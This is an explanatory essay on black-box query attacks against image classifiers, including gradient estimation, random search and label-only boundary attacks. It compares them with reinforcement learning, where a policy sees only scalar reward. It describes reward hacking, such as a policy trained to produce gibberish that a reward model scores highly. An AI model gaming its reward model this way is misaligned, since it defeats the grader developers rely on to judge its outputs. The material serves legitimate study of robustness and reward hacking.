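# Black-box query attacks and whether scalar feedback is enough to find adversarial inputs

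## What does a query attack see, and what does a policy in training see?

A black-box query attack searches for inputs that fool a machine-learning model by submitting inputs and reading the outputs, without access to the model's weights or gradients. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which companies often offer as online services that return only a label or a score. A language model in reinforcement learning is in a similar position with respect to its grader. The model produces an answer, the grader returns a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Graders make errors, so training for high scores could push the model towards answers that the grader scores too highly, much as an attacker alters an image until a classifier mislabels it. People who work on AI safety disagree about how readily this happens, and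 query attacks are relevant because they show what a search can do without gradients.

### Adversarial inputs

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an adversarial input in the usual way, as one that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Nobody designs such inputs in a training run, so it is better to define the term more broadly, as an input that a search finds and on which a model gives a badly wrong output or score.

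In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint for people to see, which changed the label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier. A radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*, reprints the picture with GoogLeNet's labels, which were "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the change and "gibbon" with 99.3% after it.

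The pattern looks like noise but comes from a calculation. A classifier in training has a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is for a given image and label. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how the loss depends on each part of the network, gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and training moves the weights so that the loss falls. As the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, the same procedure can just as easily give the gradient with respect to the pixels. An attacker who has it knows, for every pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or slightly darker will raise the loss. The method behind the panda, which Goodfellow and his co-authors named the fast gradient sign method, uses only that direction:

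$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the loss. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the loss.

The size of $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker may make to the original input. The size of a change is measured by a rule called a norm. The panda attack uses the max norm, which counts only the largest change to any single pixel value. Its budget was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), a standard 8-bit PNG cannot store the altered picture, so this attack requires someone who can feed numbers directly into the network. Other attacks use the Euclidean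 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. By that measure, changing each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 image by one 8-bit step moves the image a distance of about 1.5, while two photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, are typically about 130 apart.

Success rates mean little without the attack's budget. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues drove a simple classifier to an error rate of 99.9%, but their budget let each pixel change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which anyone can see. They defend this choice on the ground that the digits are essentially black on white and people can still read them easily. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. A small budget guarantees that the correct label stays the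 same, so a new label is an error. There is no equivalent guarantee when a reward model scores a piece of text, so some outside judgement has to establish that the text is bad.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents both versions of the fast gradient sign method. The targeted version computes the loss for the chosen label and takes a step to decrease it rather than increase it. Targeted attacks are strictly harder, because if the attacker wants a panda classified as a gibbon, classifying it as a teapot counts as a failure. A search for high reward somewhat resembles a targeted attack, since errors that lower the score are useless to it.

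The fast gradient sign method is also a crude use of the gradient. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that works. A later refinement gives better results by taking many small steps instead of one large one and recomputing the gradient at each step.

### What comes back from one query

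All of this requires a white-box attack, one that can compute the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input. An attacker facing an online service can only submit inputs and receive outputs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) divides query attacks by what the output contains. A score-based attack receives numbers such as class probabilities, and a decision-based attack receives only the final label. The paper also lists transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradients to find an adversarial input, and hopes that input also fools the original model. Transfer avoids the problem of weak feedback because the attacker can compute the substitute's gradients.

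Real services fall in between. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) based its cases on products of the time. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for a handful of top classes, and the scores did not add up to one. Google Photos labeled pictures without giving any scores.

The table adds a policy in training, the model that reinforcement learning is adjusting, to the three kinds of attacker.

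| Feedback | What comes back from one query | What the searcher may change |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient (white-box attack) | The output, and the direction in which to move every pixel | Pixels, within the perturbation budget |
| Class scores (score-based attack) | A probability or confidence score for each class, or for the top few | Pixels, within the perturbation budget |
| Label only (decision-based attack) | The name of the top class | Pixels, within the perturbation budget |
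| One reward per rollout (policy in training) | One number for a complete response | The policy's weights; the tokens of later responses change as a result |

An attacker loses more information than it may seem when a classifier returns only a label instead of scores. OpenAI gives the example of a classifier that returns "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image slightly changes those numbers, so an attacker who wants the answer "cat" can keep the changes that raise the cat score. If the service returns only "airplane", almost every small change produces the same answer, and the attacker learns nothing from it. But the classifier still mistakes all the same images for cats, and the operator has only removed some of the information that helps an attacker find them. Whether a model has adversarial inputs is therefore a separate question from whether a given searcher can find them,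 and the sceptical case about reward training concerns the second question.

### What a policy in training receives

A policy is a probability distribution over outputs or actions. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible response, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, and it receives one reward. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, the program supplies the reward. For an essay or advice, developers use a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

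Policy-gradient methods use these numbers to change the weights. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of responses, and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in responses that scored above the group's average more probable and the tokens in those that scored below it less probable. A cap on how much any token's change in probability can count keeps the steps small. Most versions also add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting distribution, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

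The KL penalty is the closest thing in training to a perturbation budget, though the resemblance is loose. The budget is a hard limit on how far one image may move, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh the KL penalty. The penalty also depends on how much the policy's probabilities differ from the starting model's, not on the distance between two texts. A bizarre response that the starting model almost never produces therefore adds a large penalty once the policy produces it often.

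The gradients in this procedure measure how each weight affects the probability of the tokens in a response. The algorithm never computes how the reward would have changed if the response had contained a different token. The reward is just a number attached to a finished text, and the update would be the same if a person had typed that number in by hand. This is true even when the reward model is a neural network running on the developers' own machines, where they could compute its gradients.

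A finely graded reward gives the policy more information than a coarse one. A reward model gives slightly different scores to slightly different responses, which puts the policy close to the position of the score-based attacker. A program that marks answers right or wrong puts it closer to the attacker who receives only labels. If all the responses in a group fail, each score equals the group average, so the comparison favours none of them. The policy is worse off than either attacker in one respect, because it can only submit responses it samples from itself, while an attacker can submit any image, including a photograph of the target class as a starting point. If the policy gives a high-scoring response a probability of practically zero, that response is never sampled or scored, so training cannot reinforce it.

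### The inference and the reply

Query attacks find adversarial inputs without access to the target network's gradients. A policy in training is similarly limited, since it has no gradient of its reward with respect to its outputs. The success of query attacks is therefore a reply to sceptics who argue that reward training is too weak a search to find such finely tuned inputs, and that the fragility of image classifiers is a poor guide to what happens when a reward model grades outputs. The sceptics point out that the best-known adversarial inputs, such as the altered panda image, were found by following the exact gradients of a fixed network.

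This exchange reflects an older worry about learned graders. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a function that judges nearly all natural inputs correctly is still unsafe as the guide for an enormous search through unnatural ones. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between a fictional pessimist and optimist, the pessimist expects any learned function to have "weird squiggles" that become deadly once a powerful AI optimises over them. The optimist answers that adversarial inputs often reflect features that help prediction, and that training on such inputs may repair the fault. Neither speaker discusses how strong a search would have to be to find the squiggles.

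*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that when a reward model supplies the training signal, the main system is trained partly to exploit that model. Its table of subjective ratings gives reinforcement learning on a learned reward "high" for the incentive to exploit the grader but only "medium" for the ability, and the text concedes that the adversary in practice may be a "relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method for adjusting weights). According to a summary of Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he doubts the adversarial framing because he thinks machine-learning systems in training face adversaries less than computer systems do, so habits of thought from computer security transfer badly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking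 as Institutional Design* (2026) accepts the word "adversarial" in a weaker sense, in which the policy maximises whatever combination of checks makes up the reward and nothing in the objective steers it around any gaps.

That last description seems the most accurate. An attacker looks only for errors, while training reinforces a better answer as much as an error with the same score. The absence of an adversary therefore doesn't protect the grader, but we can't assume that results from deliberate attacks on models also hold for training.

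### Three claims

The reply to the sceptic can mean several things, and the evidence for them is of very different strength.

Scalar feedback, a single number or label per attempt, is enough to find at least some adversarial inputs without the target model's gradients. Ilyas and colleagues showed this for image classifiers. With a max-norm budget of 0.05 on a standard ImageNet network, their score-based attack produced the chosen wrong label for 99.2% of 1,000 test images, and their attack using only the top label did so for 90% of 100 images. Zhang and colleagues showed it for a leading reward model, using reinforcement learning. They trained a language model with the reward model's score as the only feedback until it produced gibberish with a mean score of 43.78, while answers written by GPT-5 averaged 17.48. The same set-up averaged −18.15 before training, so the high score came from the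 search. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to find poor responses that large reward models score highly.

A further claim is that the search can do this within a practical number of queries. The two image attacks above needed a median of 11,550 queries when the classifier returned scores and 2.7 million when it returned only the label. How many queries are practical also depends on who makes them. An outsider pays the service for each query and may run into limits or a ban. A training run makes its queries anyway, because every rollout needs a score. Zhang and colleagues scored 512 responses in each training batch, eight for each of 64 prompts. A number of queries that would stop an outsider may be routine inside a laboratory, although a rollout from a large model takes far more compute to produce than a slightly altered photograph.

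The strongest claim, and the one that matters for how developers train models, is that ordinary reward training finds adversarial inputs in practice. The attack on the reward model does not establish this, because Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty and placed a fixed scrambling of tokens between the policy and the reward model. Fluent text from the policy therefore reached the reward model as nonsense, and the search started in a region that an ordinary policy would rarely visit. Ordinary training does produce reward hacking, where a policy gains high reward in a way the designers did not intend. But the familiar cases that Zhang and colleagues list are answers that run too long or flatter the reader, and these still look like reasonable text. The strongest claim is easy to accept if a padded answer with an inflated score counts as an adversarial input, but if the term covers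 only inputs as alien as the gibberish, the claim needs evidence from training runs in which nobody was trying to break the grader.

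## How does an attacker search when the model returns scores?

An attacker who receives class scores can estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute, by comparing the scores of two images that differ slightly in one colour value and repeating this for each value. This is a form of zeroth-order optimization, which optimizes a function using only its values. Zeroth-order attacks differ mainly in which images the attacker submits, and some of the most effective ones don't estimate the gradient.

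### One colour value at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses the most direct version of the idea. The attacker first reduces the class probabilities to a single number. For an untargeted attack, this is the logarithm of the correct class's probability minus the logarithm of the highest probability among the other classes. The number is positive while the classifier is right and reaches zero where the label changes. The logarithms help because a well-trained classifier often puts nearly all its probability on one class, which would otherwise dominate the others.

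The attacker then raises one colour value by a tiny amount $h$ and submits the image, lowers the same value by $h$ and submits again, and divides the difference by the distance between the two:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ is the number the attacker wants to reduce, and $e_i$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position $i$. Chen and colleagues set $h$ to 0.0001. Each slope requires two queries. Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers, so a full gradient requires 536,406 queries. At ten milliseconds per query, submitted one after another, one gradient takes about an hour and a half, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

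The ZOO attacker never computes a full gradient. The attacker picks 128 colour values at random, estimates the objective's slope with respect to each, changes them all together and then picks another batch. The objective also includes the squared Euclidean distance from the original image, which favours small perturbations without setting a fixed limit on their size.

Chen and colleagues also made the search space smaller. The attacker searches for a 32-by-32-pixel pattern and enlarges it to cover the image, which leaves only 3,072 numbers to adjust. A pattern this coarse may be unable to fool the classifier, so when progress stalls, the attacker continues from it with a 64-by-64 pattern, sampling more often from the regions that earlier steps changed most. In one example, the coarse search failed to get a picture of a bagel classified as the target class, but the resulting noise showed which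 parts of the picture mattered, and the attacker used this to choose pixels at the next size.

### Random directions in opposite pairs

Ilyas and colleagues measured slopes along random directions instead of along single colour values. A direction here is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, one for each colour value, so a small move along it changes the whole image slightly. For each direction $u_i$, the attacker submits the image shifted a short way along it and the image shifted equally far the opposite way. With $n$ directions and a shift of size $\sigma$, the estimate is

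$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

where $F$ is the probability of the class the attacker wants. In Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the same work, the algebra shows what this sum does. Each bracket divided by $2\sigma$ is approximately the slope of $F$ along $u_i$, so the estimate is an average of the random directions, each multiplied by its slope. A direction along which the score rises steeply counts for a lot, a direction along which it falls counts in reverse, and a flat direction drops out.

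The method is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), a technique that raises the average of $F$ over a cloud of random points around the current one. If $\pi(\theta \mid x)$ is the density of that cloud, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[F(\theta)] = \mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta)\,\nabla_x \log \pi(\theta \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side contains values of $F$ but no gradient of $F$, so the attacker can estimate it from queries alone. REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm, uses the same identity. For a normal distribution, the term multiplying $F(\theta)$ is the random direction divided by $\sigma$. Strictly, the attacker estimates the gradient of a slightly blurred score. Using opposite pairs doesn't change the average result, but it makes the estimate less erratic by cancelling the large value that both scores share.

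As in the fast gradient sign method, the attacker uses only the sign of each number:

$$x^{(t)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{(t-1)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_t)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ pulls back any value that has moved more than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ from the original image. To lower a score, the attacker changes the plus to a minus. The attacker repeats the estimate and the step until the classifier returns the target label or the queries run out. The main experiment capped queries at one million. Under a fixed cap, using more directions per estimate makes each step more reliable but leaves fewer steps.

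An attacker can guide the search with any number they can calculate from the model's output, even if it isn't a class probability. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, whose full list of labels is unknown to outsiders. They started from a picture of a rifle and minimised the highest score that the service gave to any label resembling "gun".

### An example with three colour values

Suppose an image has only three colour values and the score is linear with gradient (3, −1, 2). Raising the first value by a small amount $\sigma$ then raises the score by $3\sigma$, and raising the second by the same amount lowers the score by $\sigma$. The attacker wants a higher score but doesn't know the gradient. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the two random directions be (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1).

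| Query | Change to the image | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $+\sigma\,(1, 1, -1)$ | 0 |
| 2 | $-\sigma\,(1, 1, -1)$ | 0 |
| 3 | $+\sigma\,(1, -1, 1)$ | $+6\sigma$ |
| 4 | $-\sigma\,(1, -1, 1)$ | $-6\sigma$ |

The slope along (1, 1, −1) is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so that pair contributes nothing. The slope along (1, −1, 1) is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. The estimate is therefore

$$\hat g = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,0\cdot(1,1,-1) + 6\cdot(1,-1,1)\,\big] = (3,-3,3)$$

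The second and third numbers are the wrong size, but every sign is right. The step uses only the signs, so the attacker moves exactly as they would with the true gradient. This took four queries, whereas two-sided differences along each colour value would have taken six.

Luck played a part, because (1, −1, 1) has the same signs as the gradient. Counting a direction and its reverse as one, there are four directions made of ones and minus ones, which form six pairs. Three of those pairs give an estimate with every sign right, and the other three get one sign wrong. For instance, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) give the estimate (2, 2, 2), which would push the second colour value the wrong way. The signed step would still raise the score, but by $4\eta$ instead of $6\eta$. Averaging over all four directions gives exactly (3, −1, 2), but that takes eight queries.

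*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) describes one-sided differences, in which the attacker compares each altered image with the same unaltered one. This takes one query more than the number of colour values, so the three values here need four queries, and the estimate is exact if the score is linear. Random directions therefore save no queries with three colour values. They become useful with hundreds of thousands of values, because the attacker can stop after a few dozen directions and take a step using a rough estimate.

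*Prior Convictions* tests how rough a gradient estimate can be and still fool the classifier. The experimenters took the true gradient's sign for a random 20% of the colour values and chose the other signs at random, so about 60% were right. A single step using these signs, with a max-norm budget of 0.05, made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of the images.

### Reusing earlier estimates

An NES attacker estimates the gradient afresh at every step. Ilyas and colleagues prove in *Prior Convictions* that, when the attacker makes far fewer queries than the image has colour values, the NES estimate is nearly the same as the least-squares estimate. The least-squares estimate is, in a precise statistical sense, the best available to an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient. To do much better, an attacker needs to know something about the gradient before making any queries.

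An attacker can partly predict the gradient from two regularities. First, the gradient changes little from one step to the next. Along the path of an NES attack, successive gradients typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, just as they tend to have similar colours.

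The attack in *Prior Convictions* takes its framework from bandit optimization, the study of repeated choices in which the player learns only the result of the option chosen. The attacker keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient. In each round the attacker draws one random direction $u$, tests the guess with a little of $u$ added and with a little of $u$ subtracted, and shifts it towards the better version:

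$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\frac{L\big(x+s(v+\delta u)\big)-L\big(x+s(v-\delta u)\big)}{\delta s}\;u$$

Here $L$ is the loss the attacker wants to raise, $s$ sets how far from the image the attacker probes, and $\delta$ sets how much of $u$ goes into the test. The attacker then moves the image a short way along $v$ and begins the next round with the updated guess. If the gradient stayed constant, $v$ would build up the same weighted sum of random directions that NES computes. But this attacker moves the image after every two queries, while an NES attacker waits for a whole batch.

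Because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, the attacker stores $v$ at low resolution, with one number for each square tile, and enlarges it before use. Tiles of $k$ by $k$ pixels reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of $k^2$. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the running guess alone reduced failures on Inception-v3 from 22.2% of images to 11.6%, and adding the tiles reduced them to 4.6%.

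Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, comment that these two priors are essentially momentum and downsampling. That seems fair, since momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) is standard in optimization, and ZOO already used enlarged low-resolution patterns. Neither prior requires knowledge of the network under attack.

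### Search without a gradient estimate

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, a method that doesn't estimate the gradient. The attacker starts with a fixed set of directions, all at right angles to each other, picks one at random, and moves the image a small step along it. If the probability of the correct class falls, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries the same step in the opposite direction, and discards the direction if that fails too. The attacker never picks the same direction twice. SimBA assumes that when a photograph is close to the boundary between two labels, the exact route across hardly matters.

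Little is lost in the three-value example. The directions are now the three colour values, and the attacker keeps changes that raise the score, as that example requires. After one query for the starting score, the attacker raises the first value and keeps the change. Raising the second value lowers the score, so the attacker lowers that value instead and keeps the result. Raising the third value raises the score, so that change stays too. After five queries, every colour value in the image has moved in the direction of its true slope, whereas four queries of NES produce only an estimate of the slopes and leave the image unchanged. Guo and colleagues report an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update.

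Because the directions are at right angles, $T$ accepted steps of length $\epsilon$ move the image a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{T}\,\epsilon$. With a step length of 0.2, the image has moved a distance of 5 after 625 accepted steps, a small fraction of the usual distance between two ImageNet photographs.

The attacker's main decision is which directions to use. They can change single colour values or add low-frequency cosine patterns, which are broad waves of light and dark across the image. If the score were perfectly linear, either adding or subtracting a step would improve it for any direction that affected it. With real steps on a real network, Guo and colleagues found that adding or subtracting lowered the correct class's probability for 98% of the cosine patterns but only 73% of the single values. The cosine patterns also lowered it faster. However, using only these patterns restricts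 the search. In the targeted test, they had still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while single values eventually succeeded on every image.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, in which the attacker makes a random change and keeps it only if the score improves. In the max-norm version, nearly every colour value sits at the edge of the budget, exactly $\epsilon$ above or below its original value. The attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing a random sign for each of the three colour channels in each stripe. The attacker then picks a square at a random position, gives each colour channel inside it a new random sign, and submits the image. The attacker keeps the square if it narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The squares start at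 about 5% of the image's area and shrink on a fixed schedule, and the attack ends as soon as the label changes. Later squares can overwrite earlier ones, so the attacker can undo a poor step, which is not possible in SimBA.

Squares suit the way these networks process images. The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, each computing a weighted sum of a patch of, for example, 3 by 3 pixels. A filter's output can change the most when the attacker has altered every pixel in its patch. A 6-by-6 square of altered pixels contains 16 complete 3-by-3 patches. A 3-by-12 strip of the same area contains ten, and a 2-by-18 strip contains none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, among shapes of a given area, squares or near-squares contain the most complete patches. The proof covers only the largest possible response in the first layer, so it gives a reason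 to choose squares but does not show that they change the label sooner.

Their experiments support the choice of squares. Against ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet classifier, squares needed 73 queries on average. Changing the same number of randomly scattered pixels took 339 with one sign per colour channel, and 401 when every value had its own sign. All three variants fooled the network on every test image within the 10,000-query limit. Scalar feedback was therefore sufficient in each case, and the shape of the proposals affected only the number of queries needed.

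The starting stripes show how much a good proposal can achieve without feedback. Against VGG-16-BN, a different network, the median number of queries was one, so the stripes alone changed the label for at least half of the images that the attack fooled. For those images, the attacker used the network's output only to decide when to stop. Small query counts are therefore weaker evidence for the power of scalar feedback, because the attack also relies on what Andriushchenko and colleagues had already noticed about which patterns convolutional networks are sensitive to.

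### Borrowing a direction from a substitute model

Stripes and squares reflect general facts about image networks. A substitute model, the basis of transfer attacks, gives the attacker a more specific guess about the target's gradient at the image under attack. A pure transfer attack cannot correct that guess when the two models differ, but an attacker who also queries the target can.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, tilt the random directions towards the substitute's gradient. If $v$ is that gradient scaled to length one, the attacker uses directions of the form

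$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is a random direction of length one at right angles to $v$. When $\lambda$ is close to 0, the attacker mostly ignores the substitute, and when $\lambda$ is 1, the attacker simply follows it. The best setting depends on how closely the substitute's gradient agrees with the target's. A few extra queries give an estimate of this agreement, since the attacker can measure the target's slope along $v$ and compare it with typical slopes along random directions.

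Their formula shows how little agreement is necessary. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine similarity between the two gradients, $D$ the number of colour values and $q$ the number of random directions that the attacker can afford. The best $\lambda$ is 1 whenever

$$\alpha^2 \ge \frac{2q-1}{D+2q-2}$$

With fifty directions and an image of 270,000 colour values, this requires an $\alpha$ of only about 0.02. Even a substitute gradient almost at right angles to the true one is therefore a better guide than fifty random measurements, so the attacker should follow it directly and save the queries.

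Lord and colleagues rely on the substitute more heavily and combine it with SimBA's rule. The attacker steps along the substitute's gradient at the current image and keeps the step if the target's scores improve. Otherwise, the attacker tries the opposite step. If no available substitute gives a useful gradient, the attacker mixes the substitute's class scores with random weights and tries the gradient of that mixture, repeating with new weights until a step improves the target's scores. In the three-value example, a substitute with gradient (2, −1, 1) would have every sign right, and one query beyond the starting score would confirm it.

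With one substitute, the median attack on VGG-16 took six queries, and 99.9% of attacks succeeded. When Lord and colleagues removed the random mixtures and kept only the substitute's own gradient, success fell to 58.55%. The target's scores therefore helped the attack succeed, because the attacker could use them to reject poor steps and to tell when to try something else.

They also tested whether a fixed list of directions could work as well as a gradient computed for each image. They collected gradients from many images, extracted the main directions of variation among them, and ran SimBA with those. These directions worked much better than single pixels but generally no better than low-frequency cosine patterns, and they were far less efficient than computing the substitute's gradient at each new point.

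*Back in Black* (2021) explains that the substitute in Cheng and colleagues' method is a model trained independently on the same data as the target. Its gradients are useful because two networks that learn the same task from the same pictures come to respond to similar features. The attacker therefore learns a good deal about the target before the target returns any score. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that comparisons of query counts leave out the effort of training the substitute, which is considerable for ImageNet. Attacks without a substitute are therefore the fairer test of what an attacker can do with scalar feedback.

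### What these methods assume

ZOO, NES and the bandit attack need a score that changes smoothly, because they estimate a slope from the difference between the scores of two nearby inputs. If a service rounded its scores to whole percentages, most of these differences would be zero. Moving the inputs further apart would produce a visible difference but a less accurate slope. SimBA and Square Attack only check whether a change helped, so they can take bigger steps, but they also need scores precise enough to show small gains.

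Square Attack depends least on smoothness, which gives it an advantage when a network's local gradients are misleading (gradient masking). Andriushchenko and colleagues took an MNIST classifier trained to be robust under the max norm and attacked it with a Euclidean budget of 2.5. A white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts reduced its accuracy to 36.0%, the bandit attack to 32.4%, and Square Attack to 2.4%.

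All five methods also assume that the same image gets the same score each time. If the score contains random noise, the errors in the two scores of an opposite pair don't cancel, and dividing by a small $\sigma$ magnifies them. In SimBA and Square Attack, the attacker compares each new score with the one recorded at the last accepted change. If noise makes a useless change look helpful, the attacker may accept it and record a score that is too good, so later changes that help may look like failures.

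Finally, the attacker must be able to submit any image within the budget. ZOO's shift of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file, so the method needs a service that accepts exact decimal values. Text does not allow such small shifts, because nothing lies halfway between two tokens. A policy in training is also limited to responses it samples itself, so it cannot produce the exact opposite of its last response on demand.

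## Can an attacker succeed when only the final label comes back?

An attacker who sees only the top label can still find adversarial inputs, often about as close to the original image as those from white-box attacks. This is difficult because small changes to an image rarely change its label, as in OpenAI's airplane example. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) describe the resulting objective as a step function. It is flat except at the decision boundary, where the label changes, so any slope estimated on the flat part is zero.

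The attacker usually starts with an image that already gets the wrong label, even if it looks nothing like the original, and moves it towards the original while keeping that label. The queries then fall near the decision boundary, where a small change to the image can change the label.

### Starting from a success

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced this approach as the Boundary Attack. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, which is redrawn if the classifier gives it the original label. A targeted attack starts from any image that the classifier already assigns to the target class.

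An attacker can start from an image that the classifier labels correctly. In one example, the attacker starts with a photograph of a dalmatian and moves it towards a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people see a cat with no trace of the dog, but the classifier still returns "dalmatian".

Each move consists of a random sideways step, which keeps the distance to the original the same, and a short step towards the original. The attacker checks the label after each step and rejects the step if the image is no longer misclassified. The attacker also uses the labels to adjust the step length. Over a short distance the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all random sideways steps should leave the image misclassified. The attacker shortens the steps if far fewer do and lengthens them if half or more do. The attack ends when even tiny steps towards the original fail.

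On ResNet-50, the median squared change made by Brendel and colleagues' attack was less than half that of one leading white-box attack, by Carlini and Wagner, and about a third larger than that of another, DeepFool. Brendel and colleagues used an average of 1.2 million queries per image.

The Boundary Attack also succeeded against networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that makes the gradient almost vanish. The fast gradient sign method failed against these networks. The median squared change the Boundary Attack needed was 17% larger than on an undefended network for MNIST, and a little over twice as large for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The defence mostly hid the gradient and did much less to move the boundary, so it gave little protection against an attack that doesn't use the gradient.

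### Locating the boundary by bisection

In the Boundary Attack, the attacker discards failed steps and learns almost nothing from them about where to go next. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses failed steps as well as successful ones. Its attacker finds the boundary, estimates which way it faces, takes a step and repeats.

Finding the boundary takes few queries. The attacker has one image with the wrong label and one with the original label, so the boundary must cross the line between them. The attacker submits the image halfway along the line, keeps the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeats the process on that half.

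Suppose the two images are 130 apart, as two ImageNet photographs typically are, and the boundary crosses the line between them at a distance of 40 from the original. The mixture at 65 gets the wrong label, so the attacker next tries 32.5. That mixture gets the original label, which places the boundary between 32.5 and 65. The mixtures at 48.75 and 40.6 both get the wrong label, so after four queries the boundary lies between 32.5 and 40.6. After ten queries, the interval is 1/1024 of the starting distance, or about 0.13. Changing every colour value by one 8-bit step would move the image more than ten times that distance.

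Ten labels carry at most ten bits of information, and bisection uses all ten because the label is in doubt at every query. A small random change to an image far from the boundary wastes a query, since the attacker could have predicted the label. If the line being searched crosses the boundary several times, however, bisection finds only one crossing, and a nearer one may exist.

### Estimating a direction from labels

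With the image at the boundary, the attacker shifts it a short way in many random directions and records each label. Let $\phi$ be +1 if the shifted image has the wrong label and −1 if it doesn't. The estimate is the average of the directions, each multiplied by its result:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

Here $B$ is the number of directions and $\delta$ is the length of the shift. The formula resembles the NES estimate, except that a plus or minus sign replaces the measured change in the score.

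Suppose the image with three colour values and gradient (3, −1, 2) sits on the boundary, and the wrong label appears when the score rises. The attacker tries (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). The first two raise the score and produce the wrong label, while the third lowers it and doesn't. The attacker therefore adds the first two directions and subtracts the third, which gives (3, −1, 1). This estimate has the same signs as the gradient after three queries that returned one bit each, although a less convenient set of directions would have given a poorer estimate.

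If the image had been well inside the correct-label region, all three results would have been −1. The sum would then be (−1, −1, −3), which depends only on the directions the attacker tried. Moving in that direction would lower the score. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reduce this problem by subtracting the average result from each result before multiplying, so a batch of identical labels gives an estimate of zero. Group Relative Policy Optimization subtracts the group's average reward in the same way.

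The attacker must place a real image very precisely on the boundary because it has so many colour values. With 150,528 values, a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, and a shift of length $\delta$ typically moves the image only about $\delta/388$ towards or away from it (388 is the square root of 150,528). If the image is much further than that from the boundary, nearly all the shifted copies get the same label. With the paper's settings for Euclidean distance, the bisection must be accurate to about one part in 58 million, which takes 26 queries. For images 130 apart, the shift is then under 0.001, which is less than one 8-bit step in a single colour value. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would round it away.

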